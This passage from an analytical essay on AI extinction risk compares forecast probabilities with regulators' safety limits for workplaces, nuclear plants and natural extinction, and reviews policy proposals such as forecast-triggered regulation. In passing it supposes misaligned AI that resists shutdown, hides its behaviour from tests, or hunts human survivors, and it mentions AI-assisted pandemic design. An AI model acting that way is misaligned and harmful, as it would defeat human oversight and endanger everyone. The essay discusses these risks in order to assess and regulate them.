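The opposite mistake is to find a story more believable because it has more detail. Each added detail is another thing that could be wrong, but a vivid account of machines in the bloodstream may feel more likely than a bare statement that AI kills everyone. Carlsmith had some doubts of this kind about his own argument. He suspected that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and noted that most of the people he discussed the argument with were already worried about AI.

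Writing out a chain partly helps, because the forecaster has to multiply the probabilities of the details instead of just picturing them. Extinction also doesn't depend on any particular story. If the tiny machines are impossible, an AI might use a virus, so the fourth step has to cover both. But a scenario can still influence the numbers in the chain. Someone who has just read Soares's account may well write 0.6 for the last step instead of 0.2, which alone would triple the answer.

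El Louadi makes a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance and the power of a few large companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts a similar argument by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Such distraction may be a good reason to spend less time discussing extinction, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

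### Routes through human misuse

Misalignment is the step a disaster could most easily bypass. An AI that obeys someone who wants to kill everyone is dangerous because it does what its user intends. Carlsmith and Bates's 1.6% estimate both exclude such cases. Bates's respondents gave an average 37.5% chance that, if AGI comes and proves hard to align, somebody will deliberately give it a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. The calculation then excludes those scenarios because an AI that follows orders isn't out of control.

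An estimate built from a chain of steps can leave out more risk than it includes. Bentham's Bulldog's full chain gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, but he puts the risk from misuse at 8%. If the two risks don't overlap, they total 10.6%, about four times the chain's result. Neither estimate is limited to ten years.

An engineered pandemic is the most familiar route. AI might help a small group design a virus that spreads easily before it causes symptoms, find a laboratory to make it, and plan its release in many cities at once. Such an attack could kill an enormous number of people well before anyone builds a vastly superhuman AI, so this route doesn't depend on the first step of the chain either.

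Killing everyone would be much harder. Carlsmith contrasts a nuclear accident, whose damage spreads without intent, with an opponent that resists attempts to stop it. A virus is more like the accident, because it can evolve but can't plan a search for people on remote islands or in sealed shelters. A hostile AI could release the virus and then hunt for survivors. Harms mentions a worse possibility, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which might kill all existing life.

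Suppose there is a 5% chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophic pandemic by 2036, and a 2% chance that such a pandemic would kill everyone. With these invented numbers, misuse would add 0.1 percentage points to the lower estimate, raising it from 0.84% to about 0.94%. If the chance of the pandemic killing everyone were 20%, because mirror-image organisms or something similar turned out to be practical, misuse would add one percentage point and more than double the estimate.

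## How the risk compares with limits for other hazards

Safety regulators have long had to decide how large a chance of death is acceptable, and they usually state their limits per year. If the danger from AI stays level for ten years, the forecast converts like this:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − 0.0085)^(1/10) ≈ 0.085%, or about 1 in 1,170

The risk is unlikely to be the same every year if most of it comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet. If it doubled every year and still added up to 0.85% over the decade, it would be about 1 in 120,000 in the first year and 1 in 235 in the tenth.

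Multiplying the ten-year chance by the world's population gives the expected number of deaths:

0.0085 × 8.3 billion ≈ 70 million

The figure of 70 million deaths is an expected value, not a prediction. It averages a 0.85% chance that 8.3 billion people die with a 99.15% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone. It is useful for comparing policies, as in Gowers's calculation, but it leaves out later generations and deaths in disasters that some people survive. Humanity recovered from the Second World War, which killed roughly 70 million people, but it could not recover from extinction.

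### Limits for workplaces and nuclear plants

Extinction would kill each of us, so everyone's yearly risk of dying this way is also 1 in 1,170. We can therefore compare the forecast with limits on individual risk, such as those of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which its inspectors still use, divides risks into three groups. It treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and the lowest as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate the risks in between for their benefits, as long as whoever creates the risks reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable.

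A yearly risk of death becomes unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both groups. HSE has a separate limit for accidents at a major industrial site that kill 50 or more people. It based this limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable, after improvements, at installations at Canvey Island on the Thames.

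Nuclear regulators set stricter limits for large accidents. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers accidents that kill 100 or more people. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives benchmarks for damage to a reactor's core and for a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

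The last two columns of the table show how many times each limit the forecasts come to, if the danger stays level:

| Event | Yearly limit | 0.85% in ten years | 10% in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a given worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 | 10 |
| Death of a given member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 | 105 |
| Accident killing 50 or more at an industrial site (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | 4.3 | 52 |
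| Accident killing 100 or more at a nuclear site (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 85 | 1,050 |
| Core damage at one reactor (NRC) | 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 | 105 |
| Large early release from one reactor (NRC) | 1 in 100,000 | 85 | 1,050 |

The 0.85% forecast is within the limit for workers but exceeds all the others. The limit for the public seems the better comparison, because workers choose their jobs and get paid for them. The ten-year chance of extinction would have to be below about 0.1% to meet the public limit. The superforecasters of 2022, who estimated about 0.05% per decade, are among the few forecasters whose estimates are that low.

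The comparison also depends on when the risk occurs. In the example where the risk doubles every year, it exceeds the limit for the public from the fifth year on. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging a risk over a longer period, or on the danger being brief. By the same principle, an AI company couldn't justify one very dangerous year by pointing to nine safe ones.

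Most industries do far better than the limits require, and HSE says its limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, so the forecast's yearly risk is about 18 times as high as the risk in one of the more dangerous industries. But averaged over a lifetime, a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100, and the forecast adds less than a tenth to that.

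### The natural risk of extinction

Humanity has always run some risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how large that risk could be, given how long our species has survived. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, then:

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

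The calculation uses a cautious 200,000 years for t, the time humanity has survived so far. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would have been 10%, so the true rate is probably below that too. Using the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives a likely limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

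The AI forecast, about 0.085% a year, is 12 times the first of these bounds and 74 times the second. A species that faced this risk every year would last about 1,170 years on average.

Only surviving species can measure how long they have existed, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. If extinction rates were high, the few species that lived long enough to study their own past would mostly have developed quickly, so their histories would be short. In the researchers' simplest model, where observers arise through a single chance event, the bias loosens the strictest bound only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The method fails if observers always need about 200,000 years to appear, but the researchers find such a fixed timetable implausible.

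Humanity's long survival implies a low limit on the risk from natural hazards, but not on the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, so it can't show that 0.85% is too high for AI. If the forecast is right, though, AI is a much greater threat to humanity's survival over this decade than all natural hazards together.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The nuclear limits apply to single plants or sites, whereas the forecast covers all the AI in the world. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a large early release, the chance of at least one release would be 0.4% a year, nearly five times the yearly risk in the AI forecast. HSE warns that its limit for accidents with 50 deaths may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

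The evidence differs even more. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves and study past breakdowns, while the AI forecast rests on judgement, which is why critics call such numbers guesses. Yet even for reactors, the NRC decided in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain for its numerical goals to become licensing requirements. A single 0.85% forecast is weaker evidence than those calculations, so it shouldn't decide whether a company may train a model.

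There is still a good case for holding extinction to a stricter standard than other accidents, because nobody could tighten the rules afterwards. Regulators learn from other disasters. For example, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island prompted much of the work on America's nuclear safety goals. HSE already gives extra weight to hazards that could affect future generations.

An advisory committee to the NRC proposed in 1980 that one accident with many early deaths should count for more than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. It suggested a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. With that as an exponent, 100 deaths in one accident would count as about 250, and the deaths of 8.3 billion people as about 800 billion. The NRC left this weighting out of its final goals in 1986.

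Taken literally, though, this sort of reasoning produces limits that nobody could show AI meets. HSE's limit of a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths allows an average of one death per century. Keeping the same average for 8.3 billion deaths would require a yearly chance below 1 in 830 billion. That is far below any bound on natural extinction, and no test or forecast could show that the risk from AI is so low, so the limit would amount to a ban.

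Regulators can act without a reliable probability. HSE takes precautions when the evidence is too uncertain to assess a risk in the usual way but there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. A plausible theory of how the harm would happen can be reason enough. The NRC took a similar approach to sabotage, which resembles an AI working against its makers more than equipment failure does. In its 1983 policy, it excluded sabotage from its numerical goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but it still intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

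Rules can also target a dangerous design directly. HSE said Britain would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because boiling in its cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. A government could likewise ban companies from releasing an AI that resists shutdown, whether the forecast chance of extinction was 0.85% or 10%. Such a rule seems sounder than one based on a forecast alone, though it requires tests that a deceptive system can't pass by hiding what it would do.

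### Decisions at 0.85% and at 10%

Whether the risk exceeds HSE's limit for the public doesn't depend on which of the two forecasts is used, and whether to build the technology may not either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the risk of extinction against the wealth that transformative AI might create. In its baseline, which assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, the paper concludes that society should develop AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Both forecasts exceed that threshold if all the danger comes at once. The threshold would be higher for a society that cared more about extra wealth.

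The forecasts can lead to different decisions about expensive precautions. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that value, a precaution that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth would be worth about $8,500 per person if the starting risk is 0.85%, and $100,000 if it is 10%. A research programme costing $1,000 per person would be worthwhile in both cases, but a long pause in AI development that cost $30,000 per person in lost income would be worthwhile only at 10%.

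Even the lower forecast can justify spending large sums on reducing the risk. In most of the scenarios that Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even without counting the welfare of future generations. But the money won't buy much safety if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

### Rules triggered by forecasts

AI companies have published safety frameworks that say which model abilities would require extra precautions, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, found these thresholds largely qualitative. For example, "meaningful uplift" for someone building a biological weapon describes the right concern but gives no number that anyone could enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance and recommended that the company state the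 most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a level of harm.

Others want someone outside the companies' ordinary management to set the limits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a single project whose board would set them, perhaps more strictly for an irreversible loss of control than for a concentration of power. It says the project would probably have to pause at times. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines such thresholds but doesn't recommend using them as the only test.

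In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), Abaluck proposes using AI forecasters to trigger the rules. A public or independent agency would run several forecasters with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the chance of precisely defined disasters if the company's plans went ahead. One example is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger safeguards. A high forecast would lead to closer oversight or a pause. The company could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

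The forecasters would have inside information, and regulators could act before a model had shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck would first check the forecasters on events that resolve sooner, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. The plan relies on conditional forecasts, which AI has been relatively weak at making. Abaluck acknowledges that these forecasts can show the need for action without showing which action would help.

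People would also have more reason to influence a forecast if it could halt a company's work. Abaluck proposes penalties for companies that conceal information, and would not tell them which models are judging them. But the forecasters would also use prediction market prices. A company's rivals might trade to push up the forecast risk, and its employees might profit from inside information. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that once market probabilities affect behaviour, the design of the market becomes a matter for regulators.

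Abaluck leaves the threshold for a pause to later work, but says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a single year would require immediate action. That is a thousand times HSE's limit for the public. Neither Hubinger's 10% over a decade, which is about 1% a year if the risk stays constant, nor the system's 0.085% a year would reach that level. Both would exceed a threshold set at HSE's limit of 0.01% a year. The two forecasts would lead to different decisions only if the threshold were between about 0.085% and 1% a year.
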